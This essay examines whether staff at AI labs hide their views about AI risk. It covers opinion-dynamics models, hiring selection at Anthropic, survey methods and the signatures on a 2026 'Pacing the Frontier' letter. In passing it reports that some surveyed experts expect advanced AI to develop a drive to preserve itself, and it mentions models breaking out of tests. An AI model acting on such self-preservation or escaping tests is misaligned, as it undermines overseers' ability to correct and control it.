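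In real companies people hear more from some colleagues than from others. Gaisbauer, Olbrich and Banisch (2019), in *The dynamics of opinion expression*, built a model to study this. Its people belong to two groups with fixed opinions, and each person decides whether to speak. Connections have a weight between 0 and 1 according to how strongly the two people notice each other. Silent people contribute nothing to the climate that others perceive. A person gains by speaking if

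(weight of allies who speak − weight of opponents who speak) ÷ weight of all the person's connections > c

where c is the cost of speaking. Because people in the same group face nearly the same situation, in a stable outcome they all speak or they all keep quiet.

In this model, if everyone notices everyone equally and the cost parameter is 0.1, either the 40 worried employees or the 60 optimists can end up silent, depending on who is speaking at the start. When all the optimists talk, each worried employee has 39 allies and 60 opponents, so the worried employees fall silent. The opposite outcome is also stable, because once the 40 are talking and the 60 are silent, an optimist who considers speaking up hears 40 opponents and no allies.

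Now suppose that the worried work closely together while the optimists are scattered across the company. Connections among the worried have a weight of 1, those between the camps 0.5, and those among optimists 0.3. Even if all 100 people start out talking, each worried employee perceives 39 units of support and 30 of opposition, while each optimist perceives 17.7 units of support and 20 of opposition. The optimists feel outnumbered and go quiet, even though they are the majority.

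Gaisbauer and colleagues summarise each group's position as the ratio of its support to its opposition when everyone speaks. In this example, the ratios are γ = 1.3 for the worried and δ ≈ 0.89 for the optimists. A group can be the only one speaking if its ratio exceeds c/(1 − c), which is 0.11 here. Both groups can keep speaking only if both ratios exceed (1 + c)/(1 − c), or 1.22. A minority can dominate without mass media, contrary to what Noelle-Neumann's account might suggest.

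The researchers then replaced these calculating people with people who learn from experience, and the broad pattern held. In this version, each speaker addresses a random contact. Agreement makes the speaker more willing to speak next time, disagreement makes them less willing, and if the contact stays silent, the speaker loses only the effort of speaking. A hard core is now a set of people who feel an urge to speak and so find it rewarding in itself. When one group had enough of them, it was audible in every stable outcome, although the other group could sometimes be audible too. Raising the effort of speaking far enough for one group made that group disappear from public discussion.

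The penalties for speaking can also depend on the audience, since most of those described earlier apply to speaking in public. Worried employees could therefore dominate discussion inside the company while outsiders hear mainly reassurance. A model with only one audience can't represent both situations at once, even though they can occur together.

In one setting, with fairly weak ties between the camps, the two sides could not both stay audible if the minority made up less than 22% of the population, however close its members were. Gaisbauer and colleagues also caution that real networks contain very active, well-connected people, whereas everyone in their groups has the same connections. At a company, one popular writer on an internal channel may matter more than a dozen people who agree among themselves.

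*How social feedback processing in the brain shapes collective opinion processes* (2020) presents a related model in which members of a silenced majority each learn that speaking up is rarely supported and often challenged, so none has a reason to go first. In Castillo and Cozzo's *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025), the social network develops as people meet friends of friends and prefer to connect with those like themselves. Moderate clustering helped minorities speak, but too much entrenched the majority. Close-knit safety teams could therefore protect a minority view at one company but isolate it at another.

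### Enforcing a view nobody holds

Ordinary employees can make a minority look large by staying silent, but also by repeating its view and pressing others to do the same. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, modelled this with 1,000 simulated people on a grid, each with eight neighbours. A few true believers support a norm and never change their minds. Everyone else privately opposes it, with weaker convictions. These sceptics comply if enough of their neighbours press them to. Under somewhat more pressure, they also press others to follow the norm they dislike, so that nobody will suspect them of faking their support. The paper calls this "false enforcement".

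The cascade can start with three believers sitting side by side. Some sceptics border all three, so three of their eight neighbours are pressing them to comply. About two-thirds of sceptics have convictions weak enough that they give in at that level and begin pressing others. Sceptics a little further away then also have three enforcers next to them, although some of these are only pretending to believe. The norm spreads outward until nearly everyone enforces it. By then the believers see compliance all around them and no longer need to press anyone.

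Five believers among 1,000 people could start such a cascade if they sat together, but not if they were scattered at random. The cascade still succeeded when the researchers added an equal number of immovable opponents. By contrast, stubborn optimists rescued their side in the invented company, where every voice reached everyone. If people there had heard only their own teams, the 20 stubborn worriers would have achieved nothing by sitting together in two teams of ten, because the optimists in the other eight teams would never have heard them. In the grid model, people who give in pass the pressure on to neighbours whom the believers never meet.

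The cascades failed when people could see the whole population, unless believers made up about a third of it. They also failed when the researchers replaced more than a tenth of the local ties with random ones, because people then saw a more accurate sample of what others thought. By this reasoning, a small group should find it harder to dominate an AI company with open chat channels and mixed teams than one that keeps project teams from knowing about each other's work. MIRI's rule against asking colleagues about their work, for instance, would have cut the kind of contact that stops a cascade.

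At a safety-branded lab, false enforcement might look like an engineer who privately thinks the danger is overblown but scolds a colleague for not taking it seriously. No former employee of an AI company seems to have described doing this. It would be hard to identify anyway, because a convincing performance looks sincere to both colleagues and researchers. Centola and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty and knew of no empirical studies that clearly favoured their mechanism over other kinds of social pressure.

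In their model, sincere believers pressed others less when they already saw plenty of compliance, which sometimes allowed pockets of dissent. In one variation, sceptics who had enforced the norm for a long time came to believe in it. They no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped pressing their neighbours, and two-thirds of the population soon abandoned the norm. An optimist at an AI company might therefore have an easier time among colleagues who are really worried than among colleagues who fear they don't seem worried enough.

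Centola later tested with real people whether a committed minority could overturn a convention that a group had settled on. Research Live's *Tip the balance* gives the tipping point as 25% and discusses how a similar share of employees might change a workplace culture. Applying that figure to beliefs about catastrophe would be a mistake, because people who switch conventions mostly want to coordinate with each other and can do so without hiding what they believe.

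### Founders and chief executives

Anthropic's founders were arguably an avant-garde. Several left OpenAI while it was doing well and they could have stayed, and they expected others in the industry to follow their example. But they have run their own company since 2021, and Dario Amodei can talk about catastrophe every week without risking isolation there. His persistence today is therefore poor evidence that he belongs to a hard core, and what he did before he had power is a better indication.

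A chief executive also affects listeners differently from a stubborn engineer. The engineer makes a view more audible, and colleagues who disagree risk an argument, but a chief executive can affect their pay, their projects and whether they keep their jobs. In the terms used by Gaisbauer and colleagues, an engineer in the hard core has an unusually low cost of speaking, while a chief executive can also change everyone else's costs. If optimists at Anthropic keep quiet, deference to the founders may explain it without a spiral of silence, unless the founders' own optimism protects them.

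A good candidate for Noelle-Neumann's hard core at Anthropic would be someone of no particular rank who keeps telling colleagues that the danger is exaggerated, or that the company should stop building frontier models, long after losing the argument. Such people may exist, but none has become known outside the company while still working there. An engineer who keeps warning about extinction at a safety-branded lab doesn't qualify, because the leaders voice the same warning. Hubinger and Marks both spoke up in September 2026 at a company where their fear was respectable.

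Capabilities-focused labs offer clearer examples of people with safety concerns in that position, such as Leike before he resigned from OpenAI and the employees who signed the 2024 open letter while still at the company. When LeCun dismissed existential risk at Meta, however, he had a chief scientist's authority. A researcher who dismisses it there today, under leaders who talk about the risks of superintelligence, is closer to that position than LeCun was.

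The two sides may differ more in what they expect of the future than in their current numbers. Worried employees can expect each more capable model to persuade more of their colleagues, and rapid progress in 2026 gave them good reason to. Employees who have said for years that AI is mostly hype have seen the evidence go against them. At both safety-branded and capabilities-focused labs, the worried employees' attitude resembles that of an avant-garde, and the skeptics' resembles that of a hard core. Optimists who think powerful AI is near and manageable don't have the skeptics' problem, since fast progress fits their view.

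### When outspoken people leave

In the invented company, what happens after the stubborn people resign depends on whether their side was winning. Suppose 20 stubborn worriers have silenced all 60 optimists and then leave. Everyone heard only worried views in the last round, so the 20 ordinary worriers who remain keep speaking and the optimists stay quiet, even though optimists are now three-quarters of the staff. If everyone forgot the earlier rounds and started again, 18 optimists and 6 worriers would speak in the first round.

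Gawroński, Nawojczyk and Kułakowski (2014), in *Opinion formation in an open system and the spiral of silence*, found similar persistence in a model where people constantly enter and leave. They ran it twice, giving a leader a different opinion each time, and what others said still differed between the runs long after the leader had left. The believers in Centola and colleagues' model could also leave without ending the norm, because others had taken over enforcing it. A safety-branded lab might keep the habits of its most worried early employees for years after many of them had left.

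Departures hurt a losing side much more. When both sides of the invented company have a hard core, the 20 stubborn worriers are the only worried employees who speak up. If they resign, the split among those speaking goes from 60 against 20 to 60 against none, although another 20 worried employees still work there. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when several of its best-known safety researchers left within months of each other. Those who stayed lost allies and, in some cases, the managers who had spoken for them.

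None of these models accounts for public resignations. Coxon's resignation thread reached far more people than he could have in any meeting, and within hours some of his former colleagues were publicly agreeing with him. A worried employee's exit can therefore briefly make others easier to hear, even as the company loses that employee's voice. Optimists are more likely to leave quietly, which doesn't help anyone else speak. Their departure also raises the average level of worry among the remaining staff, even if nobody has changed their mind or held anything back.

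## Are the missing views unspoken, or are their holders absent?

A company can sound unanimous because people who disagree keep quiet, or because hardly anyone there disagrees. Few monks argue for atheism, more because atheists rarely become monks than because monks fear isolation. Selection may also explain apparent unanimity at AI companies. Optimists and doubters may be missing from the conversation at a safety-branded lab because they never applied, weren't hired or have already left.

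### How a staff comes to agree

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in 1987 that organisations fill up with similar people. Applicants choose places that suit them, managers hire those who seem to fit, and people who don't fit leave. None of these filters has to be strong, because their effects multiply. Suppose engineers are evenly divided over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, but the worried ones are twice as likely to apply to a certain lab and, if they apply, twice as likely to be hired. Worried recruits would then outnumber the others by four to one. If 90% of the worried and 60% of the others are still there three years later, the ratio is six to one, so about 86% of those remaining are worried, although nobody has kept quiet or changed their mind.

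By comparison, the average correlation in research on the spiral of silence would make an evenly divided staff sound split 55 to 45, and the strongest correlation would make it sound split two to one. The filter sizes are invented but not extreme, and the best argument for selection is that together the filters distort the conversation far more than silence usually does.

Anthropic's history fits the explanation that people with the missing views are absent. Its founders left OpenAI together, and Jacob Coxon later moved from OpenAI partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a "one-sided talent war", drawing on a report by venture capital firm SignalFire. Two months later, Dario Amodei said that many of his employees were turning down Meta's enormous offers. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees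 are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) adds that Anthropic retained staff better than Meta, OpenAI or Google DeepMind did. Dissenters also leave. Coxon left after four months, and Yao Shunyu left partly because he disagreed with the company about China.

Job moves are poor evidence of what people believe, though. An engineer might have joined Anthropic in 2025 because its products were doing well, or turned down an offer from Meta because Anthropic's shares seemed likely to be worth more. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading labs as hiring from one small pool of researchers, who also care about computing power, influence and the freedom to work in their own way. In the summer of 2026, the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer left it for OpenAI. Nothing in the coverage suggests that they differed over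 the risk of extinction.

Selection by belief should also weaken as a company grows. Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees by August 2026, over 15 times as many as when Roose visited. Its 500 or so vacancies included about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). People applying for sales jobs at a company about to list its shares may not have thought much about catastrophe. The selection argument is therefore most convincing for the researchers who joined early, when Anthropic had fewer other ways to attract them.

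### What an anonymous survey would find

An anonymous survey should find more doubters than open conversation does if doubters are present but silent, and the same number if they are absent. Survey answers must be compared with what people say at work, because confidentiality agreements could change what employees say in public even if they were completely frank with one another.

A match would not prove that selection caused it. Some staff may have arrived as doubters and sincerely changed their minds, as Jared Kaplan said many Anthropic recruits had. To distinguish selection from persuasion, researchers would need to ask the same people about their views when they join and again a year or two later.

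Employees who feel unable to voice their doubts may also leave for another job, perhaps after putting up with it for a year. A survey conducted after that would find no gap between what the remaining employees think and what they say, even though silence had driven the doubters out. A good study would therefore include former employees, who could explain what had happened.

Selection can also make silence worse, since each doubter who leaves makes the remaining ones more outnumbered. Most labs probably have some of both, so it is useful to find out how much of the one-sidedness each accounts for. If doubters are mostly absent, an anonymous poll won't find them, and a company that wants to hear their arguments will have to hire some or invite critics in.

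### Anthropic's culture interview

All candidates at Anthropic have a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues to conduct it. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer described a future in which Anthropic gave up on AI over safety worries and its shares became worthless, then asked for the applicant's reaction. A former employee said interviewers work from suggested questions, not a full script. That may be why other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue.

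A candidate on Blind, a site where people discuss employers anonymously, reported answering that they would not be happy if the shares became worthless, and that they wanted to do good and stay ethical while building a business that could last. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they wrote. This is one person's impression of the interviewer, and neither Axios nor Fore reports whether the candidate got the job. The answer was also about money and did not show the candidate's views on AI.

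The question tests whether people would put safety ahead of wealth, which is different from whether they think AI is dangerous. An optimist who expects alignment to succeed could answer it easily, and someone who wanted Anthropic to stop tomorrow might give the best answer. People who dismiss the danger would find it hardest, since they would have to be content to lose a fortune over a risk they don't believe in. If the question does filter staff by belief, it probably keeps them out much more than it does optimists.

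This interview question can't explain agreement among the earliest staff if they were never asked it. Anthropic has held culture interviews "since day one", according to its president, Daniela Amodei, but two former employees told Axios that the interviews didn't include this question in the past. Posts on Blind mention it from 2025.

Dario Amodei seems unsure how well the filters work. A source told Axios that he had expressed concern about new recruits coming for the money and not the mission. If he is right, Anthropic's newer staff differ from its older staff more than the interview is meant to allow. But the two groups may still share beliefs, because a person can join for the money and still think that AI could kill everyone.

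Amodei had sounded more confident a few months earlier, in February, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that the company had done very well at making sure "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". He was describing a climate of opinion, and employees could easily keep that faith after the facts that first justified it had changed.

An interview like this selects people who share the company's outlook, but it also teaches others to pretend they do. Suppose 100 candidates are equally able, and 60 of them sincerely share the outlook. All 60 say so and are hired. Of the other 40, 20 answer honestly and are rejected, while 20 guess what the interviewers want to hear, say it and are hired. The sincere share rises from 60% of candidates to 75% of recruits, but agreement looks total because every recruit gave the answer the interviewers wanted.

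By their first day, the 20 who pretended have also learned which answer gets approval and that everybody they will work with apparently gave it. They can't tell how many others pretended, so each may conclude that they are the only one.

Applicants can easily find out what to say in interviews. Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team*, describes the mission as "the final arbiter in our decisions", and people post the interview questions on Blind. Fore reports that some candidates have spent more than $4,000 on coaching, and these candidates are unlikely to risk the job by answering frankly about share prices. Those who join hear Amodei set out his vision for the company at an all-staff meeting every two weeks.

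A company that may one day have to give up revenue for safety has good reason to ask interviewees whether they would accept that. But as the company makes its values clearer, its managers can learn less from hearing employees repeat them.

### Are senior staff more worried?

In the thread he wrote after Coxon resigned, Marks said, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He was writing about AI developers in general and gave no figures. He leads a safety team, so he probably hears more about risk from senior colleagues than a product manager would, but he is well placed to notice such a pattern. At least three different processes could produce the pattern.

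Selection would explain why senior staff seem more worried than junior staff if the most worried people joined first and have since risen, or if the less worried tended to leave. Learning would explain it if people became more alarmed as they saw more powerful models before release, and senior staff had seen the most. Or junior staff may be just as worried but less free to say so, in which case Marks has noticed a difference in candour. An anonymous survey that followed people over several years could distinguish between these explanations.

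| Explanation | What the survey should find |
|---|---|
| Selection | Early recruits were more concerned from the start, or the less concerned left sooner; individuals' views change little |
| Learning | The same people become more concerned as they see more advanced models |
| Freedom to speak | Junior staff are as concerned as senior staff in anonymous answers, and less so only in open discussion |

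Seniority frees researchers to say almost anything in a meeting, but they have a position to protect when they talk to a reporter. Coxon wrote that senior people choose more sensible-sounding phrases for the press. If so, newspaper readers might not see the difference that Marks noticed.

Earlier in 2026, Axios wrote that most people at the leading AI companies were still optimistic about steering the technology without damage to society or large job losses. This can fit with Marks's claim, since most employees aren't senior. If both are right about private opinion, the typical quiet employee at an AI company is less alarmed than the leaders who give interviews and write essays. That would be the opposite of what people usually assume about silence at these companies, and it could be true even if nobody is afraid to speak.

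### What surveys of experts show

Surveys of AI experts give some support to selection, because people in different jobs give very different answers even in private. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who had studied machine learning or had worked or published in it. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

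Respondents fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Safety researchers leaned heavily towards the second view. Their agreement that catastrophic risks are generally overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Yet 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so people who saw AI as a tool often had some concern too.

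Field's survey collected no personal information, so respondents had little reason to hide their opinions. If safety researchers only sounded more worried because the doubters among them kept quiet, the difference between the professions should have been much smaller in this survey. That suggests the professions really do believe different things, but it doesn't show how the difference arose. People who knew safety concepts such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, were less likely to call the risks overstated. They might have become worried by studying the subject, or studied it because they were worried.

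In the survey, Field had respondents read a short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and then rate the statements again. Their opinions barely changed. This is slight evidence against people changing their views quickly, though a few minutes of reading is hardly comparable to years of conversation with worried colleagues.

Judging from the published percentages and averages, the comparison between professions rests on only seven or eight safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship in Cambridge, and about 14 people from industry. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those already interested in AI safety may have been the most likely to reply. Field didn't divide the respondents by employer, so the results can't show whether Anthropic's engineers differ from Meta's.

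### Asking people to guess

Researchers can get closer to an answer by asking employees the two questions used to detect pluralistic ignorance, one about their own view and one about everyone else's. Suppose two hypothetical labs have 100 employees each. At both, about 95% of the views people voice at meetings express worry, and the average employee guesses that 90% of colleagues are worried.

| Invented lab | Employees worried in private | Worried employees who speak up | Other employees who speak up | Average guess |
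|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few doubters | 85 | 60 | 3 | 90 |
| Many quiet doubters | 55 | 38 | 2 | 90 |

Discussion sounds the same at both labs, but the guess is off by 5 percentage points at one and by 35 at the other. If half of engineers in general are worried, selection and persuasion explain most of the one-sidedness at the lab with few doubters, and silence explains only the rise from 85% to 95%. At the other lab, silence explains nearly all of the one-sidedness.

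Small errors in the guesses would mean little. When almost everyone agrees, bad guesses can be far too low but not far too high, since nobody can guess more than 100%, so they lower the average guess. Accurate guesses also wouldn't rule out a quiet minority whose size everyone knows, so the table has columns on speaking up.

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, put the paired questions to about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents rated a series of statements beginning "I think" and later rated the same statements beginning "I think the alignment community as a whole believes". Most did not expect artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, within five years, but they predicted that the community did. Most also disagreed that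 building more capable AI and making it safe are incompatible goals, but they thought their colleagues believed this.

AE Studio's longer account, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, reports a third example, in which respondents were more hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before general AI arrives than they expected one another to be. It also covers a survey of about 250 members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and has long funded work on AI risk. They predicted that the movement would rate AI risk at 4.43 out of 5 as a promising cause, but the average rating was 3.84.

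In all four cases, people thought their community was gloomier about AI, or more devoted to the problem, than it was. The alignment researchers predicted quite accurately which lines of research their colleagues favoured, so they weren't bad at guessing in general. Selection can't explain these errors, because they concern people who were still in the group. This is the best evidence so far that a community worried about AI can overestimate its own alarm, which is what we would expect if optimists there keep quiet.

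Silence is only one possible cause. AE Studio didn't ask whether people kept their opinions to themselves, and the members who write most may be the most worried. The respondents were worried too. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, and they generally doubted that alignment research was on track. AI has advanced so much since 2024 that the answers about timing must be out of date.

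AE Studio recruited the researchers almost entirely through LessWrong. One reader there, who had quit the survey because it was too long, suspected that mainly junior and less involved people had finished it. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The respondents included at least one person from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, but AE Studio did not publish a comparison of the companies.

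Two more recent surveys ask about silence directly, but neither has published results. In 2026 the Institute for Classical Dialogue, an independent organisation, invited junior staff at safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research to report what they hold back and why. Its appeal, *“Prestige Tax”*, cites a 2003 finding that 85% of employees withheld important information from supervisors, though that study interviewed only 40 people and counted anyone who had ever felt unable to raise an issue. It also cites 2024 research suggesting that new recruits arrive willing to speak and learn to stay silent within a year. If that holds at AI companies, people should become less candid during their first year even if their opinions stay the same, which selection would not explain.

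The other survey is for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. AIWI, a nonprofit that campaigns for protections for AI employees, developed it with Coventry University and has promised a report. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank companies, so that nobody has a reason to make their own employer look better. That may make the answers more honest, but it rules out comparing safety-branded labs with capabilities-focused ones. The questions are about concerns and what stops people from raising them, so an engineer who thinks colleagues worry too much, and has never dared to say so, might not realise that the survey applies to them.

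### Hiding an answer in a list

Some employees may not trust even an anonymous survey. A list experiment protects them more, because they never answer the sensitive question by itself. A random half of the employees see four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I think the risk of catastrophe from AI is negligible". If the average count is 1.90 in the first group and 2.15 in the second, the difference of 0.25 implies that about 25% of the staff hold the dismissive view.

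Researchers would then compare this with the answers to a direct question. If only 10% of employees admit to the view in an ordinary staff survey, about 15% hold it but don't say so. If dismissive people are rare because they never joined, both methods should give about 10%.

The harmless statements that hide each person's answer also add noise. If the counts have a standard deviation of one statement, an estimate from 400 people has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so an estimate of 25% could easily reflect a true figure of 10%. With 2,500 people, roughly Anthropic's whole staff in August 2026, the margin is still about eight points. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compared three decades of list experiments with direct questions and found that people's reluctance to answer honestly usually shifted results by less than ten points. A gap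 of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance even if every Anthropic employee replied.

Pooling several labs would enlarge the sample but could conceal how many people misreport their views. For example, 20% of staff at a safety-branded lab might think the risk is negligible while only 10% say so. At a capabilities-focused lab, 40% might think so and 50% say so, because some worried people pretend to agree. If the labs are the same size, the true figure and the figure from direct questions are both 30% for the combined sample, so everybody appears honest. In *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, Hatz and Randahl (2024) found in simulations that opposite pressures pushed estimates of misreporting towards zero. They recommend thinking in advance about which groups might hide which answer, and checking the groups separately. For AI companies, that means a separate experiment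 at each lab, with larger margins of error because the samples are smaller.

A plain anonymous question from an outsider may therefore work better. Blair and colleagues argue that people misreport only if they care about someone's opinion, think that person could work out their answer, believe they know which answer that person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. An Anthropic employee who fills in a company survey could easily meet all four conditions, having learned the preferred answer at the culture interview. An outside researcher can make it much harder for Anthropic's managers to find out who wrote what, even though the answers those managers prefer stay the same.

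The employee still has to believe that the survey is anonymous. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, the technical traces that people leave when they use a website, but it also says it will keep out impostors partly by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey. An engineer nervous enough to need anonymity is likely to notice the inconsistency.

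## What the signatures on the 2026 staff letter show

No published survey compares what employees of different AI labs believe, but a public letter from 2026 provides some numbers. On 28 July, 1,134 people released "Pacing the Frontier". The organisers listed each signer's employer and let signers withhold their names, so outsiders can count how many people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta signed, and how many did so anonymously.

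### One request

The signers' only request was for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They used "automated" to mean that AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They wrote on the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone.

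Staff could sign the letter without favouring a slowdown. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of the signers and concluded that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later.

The count had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* the next day. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) put it at 1,324 on 2 August, and Fortune was still reporting more than 1,300 in September. Of the August signers, 1,134, or about six in seven, had signed before the letter was made public, and about 190 signed in the five days after. If thousands of worried employees had been keeping quiet only because they thought they were alone, seeing 1,134 colleagues sign should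 have led more of them to do the same. However, the letter had already been circulating inside the companies, and most people who wanted to sign may have had their chance.

Many of the signers were bosses, including Dario Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist, chief research officer and head of safety, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Neither Sam Altman nor Demis Hassabis was on the first day's list, but Altman told reporters the next day that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By mid-September he was promising that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman*.

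OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reports that they did so after the launch, and that two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised it. Most signers had therefore committed themselves before their employer took an official position. But they were not dissenting in any ordinary sense, because signers at Anthropic were agreeing with their chief executive and signers at OpenAI with their chief scientist.

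Meta's leaders were divided. On the day Zhao signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the talk at rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reports in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A Meta employee who signed was siding with Zhao against Zuckerberg, who has more power at the company.

### Who signed by name

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the first day's list as plain text. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 were anonymous. The table divides the signers by employer. Its last two columns use LinkedIn headcounts that the researcher Andrew Trask collected on launch day and Mowshowitz reproduces: 5,567 people at Anthropic, 10,473 at OpenAI and 10,219 at Google DeepMind.

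| Company | Signers | Anonymous signers | Anonymous share | Named signers per 1,000 staff | Anonymous signers per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 73 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 26 | 6 |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 12 | 7 |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | no headcount | no headcount |

The LinkedIn headcounts are rough. The one for Anthropic is more than twice the roughly 2,500 that Fore reported in August. About 21% of Anthropic's staff signed by Fore's figure, and just under 10% by LinkedIn's. Some of the Google signers worked outside DeepMind, including one in Google Cloud. Still, Anthropic's employees were at least three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, unless LinkedIn overstates OpenAI's size far more than Anthropic's.

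No one from xAI was on the list of signatories, even anonymously. This is a little surprising, because Elon Musk's own talk of extinction might have made signing easy there. The organisers may have had no contacts at the company.

These numbers are only weak evidence that silence hides safety concern at every lab. About 4% of staff at the three companies in Trask's count signed, and nearly a quarter of all signers withheld their names. Fear of speaking would produce roughly these results, but so would indifference, since most people ignore most petitions. The penalties thought to silence worried employees also hardly applied here, because their bosses had signed the same request.

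The signatures only partly fit a second view, that people can voice safety concerns freely at Anthropic but face consequences for doing so at capabilities-focused labs. If that were right, Anthropic should have had the most signers for its size and the smallest share of anonymous ones. It did have the most signers for its size, but 24% of them were anonymous, compared with 18% at OpenAI. If signers at the two companies had been equally inclined to hide their names, a gap this large would have arisen by chance only about one time in 40.

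The signatures fit better with the view that each company silences a different concern, though they are only a weak test of it. The letter was consistent with what leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying, and it didn't address whether Anthropic deserved its reputation or whether OpenAI should stop automating its research. If this view is right, people at both companies should have been willing to sign by name, and about four in five signers did. But the view doesn't explain why a larger share of Anthropic's signers were anonymous.

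### Why Anthropic had more anonymous signers

The keenest employees probably sign any letter first and under their own names, so a letter that more of the staff sign may draw in more hesitant people, some of whom sign anonymously. A much larger share of staff signed at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and the signers at both companies included recruiters and salespeople as well as researchers. This explanation is plausible for those two companies but fails for Google, which had the fewest signers for its size and the largest share of anonymous ones.

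Differences in employers' rules could explain the anonymous signing at Google. Press coverage of the launch mentions endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic but none from Google, so its staff had less assurance that signing was acceptable. They may also have remembered the 2024 dismissals. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow might sign anonymously even if everyone on their team agrees with the letter. The website describes all the comments as personal, but one Meta signer still added that he did not speak for the company.

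People may also want privacy from outsiders more than from colleagues. A public list of Anthropic staff is useful to recruiters, reporters and angry strangers. A salesperson might not want customers to find their name on it, and an engineer on a US visa might not want to petition the government. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who signed by name, expected trouble from outside the company, from "my accelerationist followers", meaning people online who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduces, McCoy told them that pacing would not mean pausing forever.

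The anonymous share is an ambiguous measure because it can rise or fall when signing becomes riskier. Suppose 80 people at a lab would sign by name and 20 anonymously. If the risk grew, 20 of the 80 might hide their names, raising the anonymous share to 40%. But the original 20 anonymous signers might instead stop trusting the organisers to protect them and drop out, reducing the share to zero. A low share can therefore mean that signing is safe or that only bold people signed.

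Meta may be an example of the second. Its 18% is imprecise because it had only 62 signers, but 14 of them (23%) left a public comment, compared with 4% of the signers at Anthropic and 5% at OpenAI. We would expect this if Meta's signers were mostly people who cared a great deal, though the organisers may just have asked more of them for a comment.

Even the names on the list are not always the ones signers chose. The OpenAI employee known online as Roon appears under that pseudonym, but he said he had signed with his real name and the organisers "decided it's cooler if I'm roon".

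### What the signers meant

People with almost any level of worry could sign this letter. Nate Soares of MIRI objected to that in a clause-by-clause critique that Mowshowitz quotes at length. The letter opens with the statement that a much better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares considered this a feeble way to describe a disagreement over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. He also suspected that readers and signers would understand the phrase "address emerging risks" differently. A reader might think of models that break out of a test, while a signer might mean human extinction.

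Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and thought it was the right choice. He believed that many signers would have rejected a letter that said "stop", while "pace" let people sign even if they doubted that it was time to act. He was probably right that the softer wording attracted many more signers, but including those doubters made the total a less useful measure of alarm.

The signers' views varied widely in the 70 comments that akrolsmir copied. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought that "the most likely outcomes are good" but that the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to prepare for. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. At OpenAI, Joshua Achiam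 hoped that any new government powers would not be excessive, and Joseph Krisciunas called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement".

At the other extreme, Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he resigned. Hadfield and Coxon each count as one Anthropic employee who supported the letter in the total.

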